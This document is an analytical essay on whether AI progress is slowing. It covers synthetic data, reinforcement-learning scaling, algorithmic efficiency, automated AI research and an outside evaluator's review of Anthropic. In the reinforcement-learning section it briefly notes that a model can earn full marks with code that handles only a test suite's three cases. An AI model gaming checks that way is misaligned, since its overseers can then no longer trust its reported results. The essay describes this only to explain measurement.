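A verifier is the outside source of information that requires the fewest resources. If a proof checker picks out the one valid proof among 1,000 equally plausible candidates, it adds log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits of information. A simulator works out consequences of rules that would be hard to calculate in one's head. AlphaGo Zero learned from games it played against itself because its simulator always applied the rules of Go correctly. A simulator of a factory or an economy is less reliable, and a model trained in it will learn its mistakes too.

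People can supply answers where no program can. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), a program generates many candidate questions and selects a few that target the current model's weaknesses. A strong labeller then provides verified answers, and the next model trains on these together with all earlier data. The answers add information the model lacked, even though the questions are synthetic. Experiments can also supply answers from the physical world, though slowly.

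### Reinforcement learning as a source of data

Reinforcement learning combines a model's own attempts with outside scores. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical setup for mathematics:

1. Draw 48 problems from a collection of about 53,000.
2. Have the model write 16 solutions to each, or 768 in total.
3. Give each solution a score.
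4. Change the parameters so that solutions with above-average scores for their problem become more probable and the others less probable.
5. Draw new problems and repeat with the updated model.

Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions to a problem are right. If right solutions score 1 and wrong ones score 0, the average is 0.25, so each right solution counts +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

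A task is useful for training if the current model solves it only some of the time. As the model improves, old tasks become too easy and developers need harder ones. They may build task environments, in which a model uses software tools and a program scores the outcome. Compute can produce unlimited attempts, but not unlimited good tasks with reliable scores. For example, if a test suite checks only three cases, a model can earn full marks with code that handles just those three.

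### The ceiling on reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how results improve with compute. They found that the share of problems solved, R, follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and R₀ is the starting score. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B is the steepness of the curve.

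A model with a starting score of 0.25, a ceiling of 0.61 and a steepness of 2 would score 0.43 at C_mid. The starting score is invented, but the ceiling and steepness are close to their fitted values. Three successive doublings of compute would raise the score to 0.54, 0.59 and 0.60. Khatri and colleagues, in their largest test, fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it correctly predicted the results up to 100,000.

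This looks like direct evidence of a plateau, but the ceiling applies to one model, one training method and one set of problems. It moved when Khatri and colleagues changed the setup:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Larger model | Much higher ceiling |
| More exact arithmetic in the last layer | Ceiling rises from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Better formula for the update | Higher ceiling |
| Longer solutions (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | Higher ceiling, slower start |
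| More problems per step | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| Different scaling of the scores | Little change |

The larger model, Llama 4 Scout, outperformed a model with 8 billion parameters using only a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. The effects of the other changes were not additive. Once Khatri and colleagues had combined the best choices into one recipe, undoing any one of them mainly slowed learning and barely lowered the performance ceiling.

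The S-shape also comes partly from the measure, since no model can solve more than 100% of a fixed set of problems. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the S-curve with a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which has no ceiling. Both fitted the first 200 training steps almost equally well. By step 350, a model trained only on mathematics had stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code had levelled off. Short runs therefore can't show whether a ceiling is near.

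### How much a score teaches

Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning obtains very little information per FLOP, because a model may write thousands of tokens and receive a single score. If it succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail score carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. That is 1 bit when p is 50%, and only 0.08 bits when p is 1%.

In Khatri and colleagues' standard reinforcement learning setup, a solution can be 14,336 tokens long and provides at most 1 bit of information. In pre-training, the model can compare its prediction with the actual text at every token, so the same number of tokens carries about 41,000 bits at a loss of 1.97, about that of Chinchilla. Each token also takes more compute in reinforcement learning, roughly 8 FLOP per parameter instead of 6, because the model has to generate it first. The problem gets worse as tasks get longer, since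 an attempt that takes a million tokens may still provide only one bit.

One reply is that most of the 41,000 bits are useless, since only about 8% of Chinchilla's loss was removable. That leaves about 3,200 bits. Many of those concern spelling, names and other details unrelated to solving problems, whereas the single bit from a score shows whether the whole solution worked. Nobody has measured how much this narrows the gap.

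Developers can also choose tasks that teach more. Khatri and colleagues reached a higher ceiling when they ignored problems on which all 16 solutions received the same score and dropped those that the model solved at least 90% of the time. Better pre-training may also help, because a model that succeeds on 10% of hard tasks instead of 1% gets almost six times as much information from each score. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), among models of the same size, those with more pre-training were consistently better at puzzles before reinforcement learning began.

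So far, reinforcement learning has used so little compute that its inefficiency has not mattered much. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. From that level, a developer can increase reinforcement-learning compute about 27-fold before it matches pre-training. But OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between its models o1 and o3, and at that pace 27-fold growth takes less than two generations. Ord's objection therefore applies much more strongly to future gains than to past ones. Once reinforcement learning is no longer a small share of training compute, progress will depend more on better tasks and methods, or on pre-training.

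### New abilities or sharper ones

Even if reinforcement learning remains affordable, it may only make models more reliable at what they can already do. Researchers study this using two measures. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves in one attempt, and Pass@N is the share it solves at least once in N attempts. Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning raised Pass@1, but that the original models had higher Pass@N when N was large. The trained models seemed to favor familiar solutions and to have lost some rare ones. Liu and colleagues, however, reported the same year that longer training increased the range of problems a model could solve.

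Cheng and colleagues found both effects when they trained one model from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family. In mathematics, Pass@1 usually rose while Pass@1024 fell. On BoxNet, a task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, Pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and Pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On a set of programming problems, Qwen's Pass@1024 rose or fell depending on whether its training included code as well as mathematics.

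Test results can mislead when a program gets many attempts and only its final answers are checked. Answers on AIME, a mathematics competition often used as a test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have about a 64% chance of getting a problem right at least once. Cheng and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues showing that the comparison can change when researchers also check the reasoning.

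They also compared how the Qwen model solved 240 questions before and after training. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts. Those strategies may not have been new, because a strategy that the original model used 5% of the time would be missing from 16 attempts 44% of the time.

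According to one theory, Pass@N, the chance of solving a problem within N attempts, can rise without the model learning any new strategy. If training raises the success rate per attempt from one in 10,000 to one in 500, the chance of solving the problem within 1,024 attempts rises from about 10% to 87%.

If reinforcement learning only makes rare successes common, then pre-training limits what it can achieve, and a shortage of text or compute for pre-training will eventually hold it back, which would support premise 3. But the limit may be far away, because rare successes can combine. A solution that needs five steps, each with a 1% chance of success, will work once in ten billion attempts. If training raises each step to 50%, it will work about 3% of the time. The model could occasionally take each step from the start, but the full solution is in practice a new ability, and the next round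 of training can reward it.

### Whether every advance came from a new dataset

The AI researcher Jack Morris goes further than premise 2 and argues that data explain nearly everything. In Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI*, he lists four breakthroughs and a new source of data for each:

| Breakthrough | New source of data |
|---|---|
| Deep neural networks (2012) | ImageNet's labelled photographs |
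| Transformer language models (from 2017) | Text from the web |
| Training on human preferences (2022) | People's ratings of answers |
| Reasoning models (2024) | Verifiers such as calculators and compilers |

He argues that the underlying methods mostly existed by the 1990s. He also describes researchers who spent about a year developing an alternative to the transformer and found that it performed about as well as the original on the same data. He infers that a dataset limits how much any method can learn from it.

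If Morris is right, progress comes in steps and slows whenever developers have used up the latest source of data. This supports premise 2 for each source separately, but the next source can start a new period of growth, so it doesn't imply a lasting plateau. Unlike a fixed collection of photographs or text, verifiers can be used by a better model with more compute to generate more data.

The list is not evidence that data alone mattered, because new data sources came into use together with new methods. Compilers existed for decades before language models could learn from them, and the web was full of text long before 2017. Models and hardware only later became good enough to use these sources. The claim about data is also hard to refute if any kind of feedback counts as a new source.

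Equal results from two designs don't show that nothing more can be learned from a dataset. Kim and colleagues lowered the achievable loss on a fixed body of text by changing only the training method. *From AGI to ASI* notes that the compute needed to match the 2012 result on ImageNet has since fallen by a factor of about three each year, and attributes such gains largely to many small improvements. This shows that models can reach the same result on the same data with less compute, though not necessarily that they can reach a better one.

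Morris's evidence of a slowdown is also out of date. In 2025 he pointed out that language models had scored only 5% on a recent mathematical olympiad. By late 2026, models were disproving conjectures by Erdős, and no fifth source of data is publicly known to explain the improvement.

His main candidates for the next source are video and robots. He says that people upload about 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, much more data than all the text on the internet. But a year of uploads comes to about 28 trillion tokens at one image per second and 30 tokens per image, fewer than Alibaba used to train Qwen3. Camera recordings are already plentiful, so robots could add data on the results of their own actions, such as whether a glass they picked up slipped or broke. They would have to collect this data in real time.

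## Whether better algorithms can replace growing inputs

Machine-generated data can relieve a shortage of human text, but developers can also try to get more out of the data and compute they already have by improving their algorithms. According to premise 4, algorithms won't improve fast enough for this to matter. Estimates of how fast better algorithms reduce the need for compute range from less than twofold to sixtyfold a year, partly because the estimates measure different things.

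### What the estimates measure

A tenfold gain means a newer method needs a tenth of the compute to reach the same performance. A controlled experiment can measure the gain from a single change, but to estimate progress across the field, researchers usually have to compare published models that differ in many ways.

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress comes from Ho and colleagues, who analysed hundreds of language models in 2024. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports their conclusion that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, an average of 2.5 times a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites the same work for a current trend of about threefold a year. Raw compute grew about ten-million-fold over roughly the same period. On a logarithmic scale,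 compute therefore accounts for about 62% of the combined growth and algorithms for 38%. Premise 1 is right that compute contributed more, but not by a wide margin.

Comparing models this way makes it hard to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute, because newer models have both. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill that correcting for this could shrink the estimated total gain about tenfold, which would make the average gain about twofold a year.

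Later estimates are higher. In December 2025, Ho and other colleagues estimated about sixfold a year for performance on benchmarks, with a range from one (no progress) to fifty. The same month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, estimated 16-fold to 60-fold for catch-up, meaning the reduction in the compute a later model needs to match a level already reached. A 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown found much slower progress, with the compute needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program falling 44-fold in seven years.

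| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Compute to match a 2012 image-recognition result | 1.7-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Compute to predict text equally well | 2.5- to 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Compute to reach the same benchmark performance | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| MIRI | Compute to catch up with an existing level | 16- to 60-fold |

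Catching up is easier than leading because a follower can train a small model on the output of a better one, copy published methods and aim at known tests. If the first model to reach some level took 10²⁶ FLOP, a sixtyfold gain would let a follower reach it a year later with 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But the leading developer has no better model to imitate, so it can't use imitation to get ahead by the same factor. The lower estimates are therefore more relevant to premise 4 than MIRI's.

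Estimates based on text prediction leave out improvements made after pre-training, such as teaching a model to use tools or to reason at length. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an informal estimate by Anthropic that these improvements add a further threefold gain each year. Nobody has measured this gain as carefully as the gain in pre-training.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They started with a small transformer and removed or replaced one component at a time, such as the optimizer or the method of encoding word order. For each change, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

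The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains, including the one from replacing an older kind of network with a transformer, gave a predicted factor of 21.7, but the researchers measured only 7.9 when they tested all the changes together. They estimate from other studies that the improvements they didn't test add less than another factor of ten. At small scale, then, eleven years of improvements saved less than a factor of 100.

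To explain the rest, they compared how transformers and LSTMs, the older networks, improve with compute. LSTMs read text one token at a time and keep a running memory of it. The models were tiny, with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the curves to the training runs of 2017 gave a factor of about 77. By contrast, a transformer with older components improved with compute at nearly the same rate as a modern one.

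A difference in scaling exponents explains why the advantage grows. Suppose the loss above the floor falls as C^(−0.04) with the old method and as C^(−0.05) with the new one. The saving from the new method is then proportional to

C^(0.05/0.04 − 1) = C^0.25

where C is the compute that the new method uses. Every ten-thousandfold increase in compute makes the saving ten times as large. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models, the saving grows about 1.4-fold a year even if nobody invents anything. A study that tracks efficiency over time would record this as algorithmic progress.

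The switch from Kaplan's advice on model size to Hoffmann's also saved more compute at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain at 2023 compute levels. The transformer contributed a factor of 352 and the change in model size a factor of 3.7, which together make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

This weakens the case against premise 4, because some of what looked like independent progress in algorithms came from growing compute. It also means the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. As training runs grow, a transformer seems to get more efficient every year compared with an LSTM, but it doesn't improve compared with an earlier transformer of the same design.

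The exact figures are uncertain, since the factor of 352 comes from extrapolating, over many orders of magnitude, from curves fitted to these tiny models. The study also ends in 2023, before reinforcement learning and long reasoning became major sources of progress. Its results are good evidence that the largest gains depend on scale, but they don't establish how much of today's progress depends on it.

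### If data and compute stopped growing today

To separate the gains that need growing inputs from those that do not, suppose that from tomorrow AI companies received no more chips or human writing, but research continued.

At first, developers could still enlarge their training runs by using chips they already have. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had enough chips for a run ten times the size of Grok 4's, which would provide about 17 months of growth at the usual rate of fivefold a year. However, such a run would take chips away from experiments and customers, and a company could make this shift only once.

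Existing abilities would also require less and less compute for some time, as small models caught up with large ones. This would free chips for longer reasoning or for reinforcement learning, which can keep producing its own data wherever a verifier exists. Small models would gain less from imitating the best model as they approached its level, unless the best model also kept improving.

Better algorithms could keep progress going for longer, but probably more slowly than the headline estimates suggest. The small-scale results of Gundlach and colleagues are the closest we have to a historical test, because they show how much eleven years of inventions improved efficiency when compute was held at a low level. The gain was less than 100-fold, or less than about 1.5-fold a year. If effective compute had been growing 15-fold a year, a fall to 1.5-fold would reduce the pace of growth to about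 15% of what it was, measured on a logarithmic scale.

The true figure could be higher, because now that compute is no longer small, an invention as important as the transformer would bring a very large gain at once. It could also be lower, because the researchers behind the inventions of 2012 to 2023 had larger and larger experiments to learn from. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, in which experimental compute alone drives better algorithms, the growth rate of efficiency would fall towards zero. The one-time gains might therefore last a year or two, while improvements from new ideas could continue for decades at a rate nobody can confidently predict.

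### Whether researchers can replace experiments

If compute stopped growing, the speed of algorithmic progress would depend on whether more or better researchers could make up for a lack of experiments. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for 1,000 experiments a year, and 5% of them lead to a useful improvement. Hiring ten times as many people wouldn't provide chips for more experiments, but if the larger staff chose experiments more carefully and raised the success rate to 20%, the laboratory would make 200 improvements a year instead of 50. If they also found a way to run each experiment with half the compute, it would make 400.

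Better choices alone can't raise the number above 1,000. Beyond that, research labour can replace compute only by reducing the compute each experiment needs. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a study for Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) expect this to happen. They accept that a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run in parallel, and that training each new generation of models can take months. But algorithmic improvements have made both experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so they think researchers could keep speeding them up.

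Smaller models make experiments cheaper, but some gains are hard to see at small scale. A team that compared transformers and LSTMs only at the easy loss target would have measured a gain of 7.9 and missed most of the later advantage. Testing at several sizes helps. Gundlach and colleagues detected the different exponents this way, with models that almost anyone could afford to train. Small experiments can replace some large ones, but a developer still takes a risk by relying on a curve that nobody has checked at full size.

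Past data can't easily settle the dispute because the number of researchers and the supply of compute grew together. If both double every year and algorithms improve threefold, the improvement might come from more researchers, more compute or both.

### AI systems as researchers

The dispute matters more if AI systems can do the research, because their number could grow much faster than the number of human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that global research effort increases by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work AI systems can do grows more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive work.

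Eth and Davidson ask what would happen if AI systems could fully automate AI research while the stock of chips stayed the same. Better software would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who would then improve the software further. Against this, each improvement becomes harder to find once researchers have made the easy ones. In a simplified version of their model, the level of software S depends on the total research effort so far, E:

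S ∝ E^r

The exponent r is the number of times software doubles whenever total effort doubles. If yearly effort grows in proportion to S, each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before:

| r | Time for four successive doublings, if the first takes 12 months |
|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12 and 12 months |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48 and 96 months |

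In all three rows, each doubling takes more effort than the last. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, because research effort then grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

To estimate whether r is above 1, Eth and Davidson compare how fast software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown. If software efficiency doubled every 8 months and the number of researchers doubled every 12, r would be 1.5. Based on evidence from several areas of machine learning and computer science, they conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, so automated research could keep accelerating.

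That conclusion depends on attributing to researchers gains that may have come from growing compute. In the example, if half of the progress came from larger experiments, r for research effort alone would be 0.75, and each doubling would take about 26% longer than the last. Counting scale-dependent gains as pure software progress would raise the estimate of r further. The model therefore shows what an explosion would require, but whether it predicts one depends on how far labour can replace compute, which remains unsettled.

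In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) doubts that any field can escape falling returns for long. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish go first. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Computer chips doubled in capacity every two years between 1971 and 2014, but the industry's research productivity fell eighteen-fold, so companies had to spend far more to maintain that pace.

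The chip figures also suggest that progress can accelerate even when ideas become much harder to find. Over those 43 years, an eighteen-fold increase in research effort, or about four doublings, supported more than twenty doublings of chip capacity, so r in the simplified model was about 5. If the supply of researchers had doubled every time chip capacity did, progress would have accelerated. The comparison is imperfect because chip research also needs factories and laboratories, and AI software may not have a similar r.

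This reply does not answer Thorstad's further argument that rapid growth often slows after a while, as world population growth did after the population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. Even if r is above 1 today, it could fall as easy improvements run out. But Thorstad is arguing against the claim that AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. A laboratory could break the growth-rate plateau by doubling its pace for several years without producing AI anywhere near that intelligent.

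The futurist Ramez Naam argued on the blog Noahpinion in September 2026 that the feedback is real but weak. He estimated that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. On the simplest interpretation, each round of improvement in a self-sustaining loop would be as large as the last. At one-fifth of that strength, an initial 10% improvement would lead to another 2%, then 0.4%, and so on, for a total of about 12.5%.

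Naam distinguishes three things that people call "recursive self-improvement": AI that makes human researchers more productive, AI that works with increasing autonomy but still faces falling returns, and a runaway loop. He refers readers to a guide by Tom Cunningham for the term's many other meanings. He points out that OpenAI's models reached 80% reliability without human help only on research tasks that take people about 15 minutes. A chart from Anthropic shows its models collaborating on or leading more than 90% of research tasks but completing none entirely on their own.

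These observations are evidence against fully automated research in 2026, but not against a substantial speed-up from AI that assists people. Naam expects progress to be extremely fast compared with almost any other technology. He also warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data are needed.

### METR's review of Anthropic

Better data became available two months later, though heavily edited. METR, the outside evaluator that worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, published its findings on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and took no payment, though Anthropic provided free access to its models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR's description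 of its evidence, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, staff numbers, code, spending on AI agents and about 15 interviews.

METR's main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

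| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest models | 1.7 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 to 3 plausible) |

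Bot Mutiny reports METR's suggestion that the figure across all developers is lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either could make the acceleration look larger than it was.

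If METR is right that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, software must have improved much faster. For a rough calculation, suppose that compute used to grow fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, and that the index rises with the logarithm of effective compute. Doubling the index's old pace with no change in compute growth would then require efficiency to grow 45-fold a year. Reaching 1.3 times the old pace, the lower end of METR's range, would require about sevenfold growth. Because 45-fold growth would be so far above past estimates, the index may also have risen for other reasons, such as training aimed at the kinds of task it contains.

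METR's best guess is that about 80% of the acceleration comes from AI's help with research. If progress is now twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but METR did not think these factors could explain why it lasted.

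Staff gave far higher figures in informal polls. Those who used the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them and individual gains don't translate directly into faster progress for the company.

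Anthropic had published similar figures in *When AI builds itself*. The median estimate among 130 research staff polled in March 2026 was about four times as much output with Mythos Preview. Anthropic also found that engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code, but said this almost certainly overstated the real gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* sets a stricter test, in which AI must help the company as much as if every technical employee could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. It considers a gain that large very unlikely.

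A twelvefold speed-up and a 1.7-fold speed-up need not contradict each other. If AI makes 44% of the work twelve times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process takes about 60% of the original time, a speed-up of 1.7. Even if AI made that 44% instantaneous, the overall speed-up would be only 1.8. The unchanged part could include waiting for training runs and experiments, in which case further gains in research labour would soon bring little.

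Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Rodriguez reports that the removed material includes most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, but accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check.

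METR disagreed with the company despite the redactions. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration. The report denied that Anthropic's models had reached the company's warning threshold, the point at which AI compresses two years of progress into one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that they had reached it by mid-July.

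In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, the most important finding for premise 4 is that METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would seriously hold back progress within the next 12 months. METR was not confident in this assessment, which had changed several times as it received more detailed information, and Anthropic redacted the underlying analysis. Anthropic's compute was growing throughout the period, so even the unredacted evidence could not show how much AI researchers would achieve if that growth stopped.

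## Whether the growth rate has levelled off

If limits on data and compute were already slowing AI, measurements of what AI systems can do should show it. This is hard to check, mainly because capability has no natural unit. Lewis (2026), in the Effective Altruism Forum essay *General capability*, compares it with temperature. One degree Celsius is the same difference everywhere on the scale, but one more point on an AI test may reflect a small gain in ability or a very large one. Scores usually show which of two models is better, but anyone who claims that progress is exponential, or has hit a wall, also needs to know how much better.

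No existing measure solves this problem. Still, a slowdown that appeared on several measures built in different ways would be hard to explain away.

### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses a statistical procedure to place the ability of every model and the difficulty of every test on a common scale. This is possible even though the models take different sets of tests, because the sets overlap. When models reach the maximum score on an old test, harder tests extend the scale.

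A slowdown would appear on this index as fewer points gained per year. Epoch AI found that the best score instead rose about 90% faster after April 2024, at about 15 points a year compared with about 8 before. The pace has stayed close to that since. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports 14 points a year since late 2024 by Epoch's estimate, and 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index. The difference between these figures is poor evidence of acceleration because they cover different periods and come from different versions of the index.

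A steady gain of 14 to 16 points a year fits one sense of a growth-rate plateau, since the pace rose in 2024 and has not clearly risen again, but it contradicts a slowdown. It also gives the plateau argument little support, because the index settled at nearly twice its earlier pace during the years when data and pre-training compute were supposed to be running short.

A different unit gives a different picture. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling in the length of task that a model can complete with 80% reliability. The same progress then looks like this:

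| Index points per year | Doubling time of task length | Growth in task length per year |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.5 months | 3-fold |
| 14 | 4.3 months | 7-fold |
| 16.4 | 3.7 months | 10-fold |

A plot of the index is a straight line after 2024, while a plot of task length in hours gets steeper every month.

The public index may also lag the best models. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, one could still argue that Anthropic's pace had not changed apart from a single jump with Mythos. Once METR counted the internal models, that argument no longer held. But one company can speed up without the field doing so. Naam attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to catching up with its rivals. If the best score in the field rises 14 points a year and a company that starts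 7 points behind catches up within a year, that company gains 21 points, one and a half times the frontier's gain, even though the frontier has not sped up.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures capability by the length of the tasks that a model can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then lets models try the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

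p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = eˣ / (1 + eˣ)

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the time the task takes a person, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The constant h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If β is 1 and h is 4 hours, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80% reliability is then one hour, a quarter of its horizon at 50%.

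The horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model works on them. It is also an average over uneven results. For example, METR first put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

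On this measure, a constant doubling time means steady exponential growth, and a slowdown would lengthen the doubling time. Between 2019 and early 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. The later values, which Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists in rounded form, imply much shorter doubling times:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Doubling time since the previous row |
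|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

The last value is much less certain than the others, because METR was running out of tasks that the best models could not do. At the start of 2026, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which also changed its estimates for older models. Soon afterwards, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The doubling time since GPT-5 would be about eight months at the low end of that range and about six weeks at the high end, so the measurement was compatible with either a marked slowdown or a sharp acceleration.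 In May, METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published a replacement, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It reports results on a new set of tasks. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), many of the added tasks would take people far longer than any in the old set, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the news site The Information, that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that would take a person about one working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

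These figures are second-hand, and a horizon on the new tasks may not be comparable with one on the old. If they are roughly right, growth has not slowed on this measure. They would also be near the top of the range that Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, expected in January 2026. She predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year and gave only a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered that forecast much too conservative.

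A doubling time of 3.6 months is close to what Naam's rule of thumb gives for 14 to 16 points a year. This agreement is partly expected, because the rule was derived from models that METR had tested, but it does suggest that the relationship between the two measures has not changed much since then.

### How a ceiling can pass for a plateau

Suppose that ability rises by the same amount every year, and that the share of a benchmark's problems models solve follows an S-curve as ability rises. The yearly scores might be 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The gains are 10, 38, 38 and 10 points, so progress would appear to speed up and then slow down even though ability rose at a constant pace.

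FrontierMath scores followed such a path in less than two years. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that the best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems when the test appeared in November 2024. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of a later, revised set, so the next model can gain at most two points on that set, however good it is.

Harder problems show whether mathematical ability itself has stopped growing. GPT-6 Astra solved only 2 of 68 conjectures in the benchmark run of FrontierMath Erdős, which leaves later models plenty of room to improve. In late November, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that Anthropic had since shortened the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If mathematicians confirm that the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis, the proof would be a far larger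 advance than the last two points on FrontierMath could measure.

A test's ceiling can also be lower than 100%. If the scoring program rejects correct answers to one problem in ten, scores will stall at 90%, and the missing 10% will look like problems that models cannot solve. METR removed several tasks from its set because their descriptions were confusing or their scoring contained errors.

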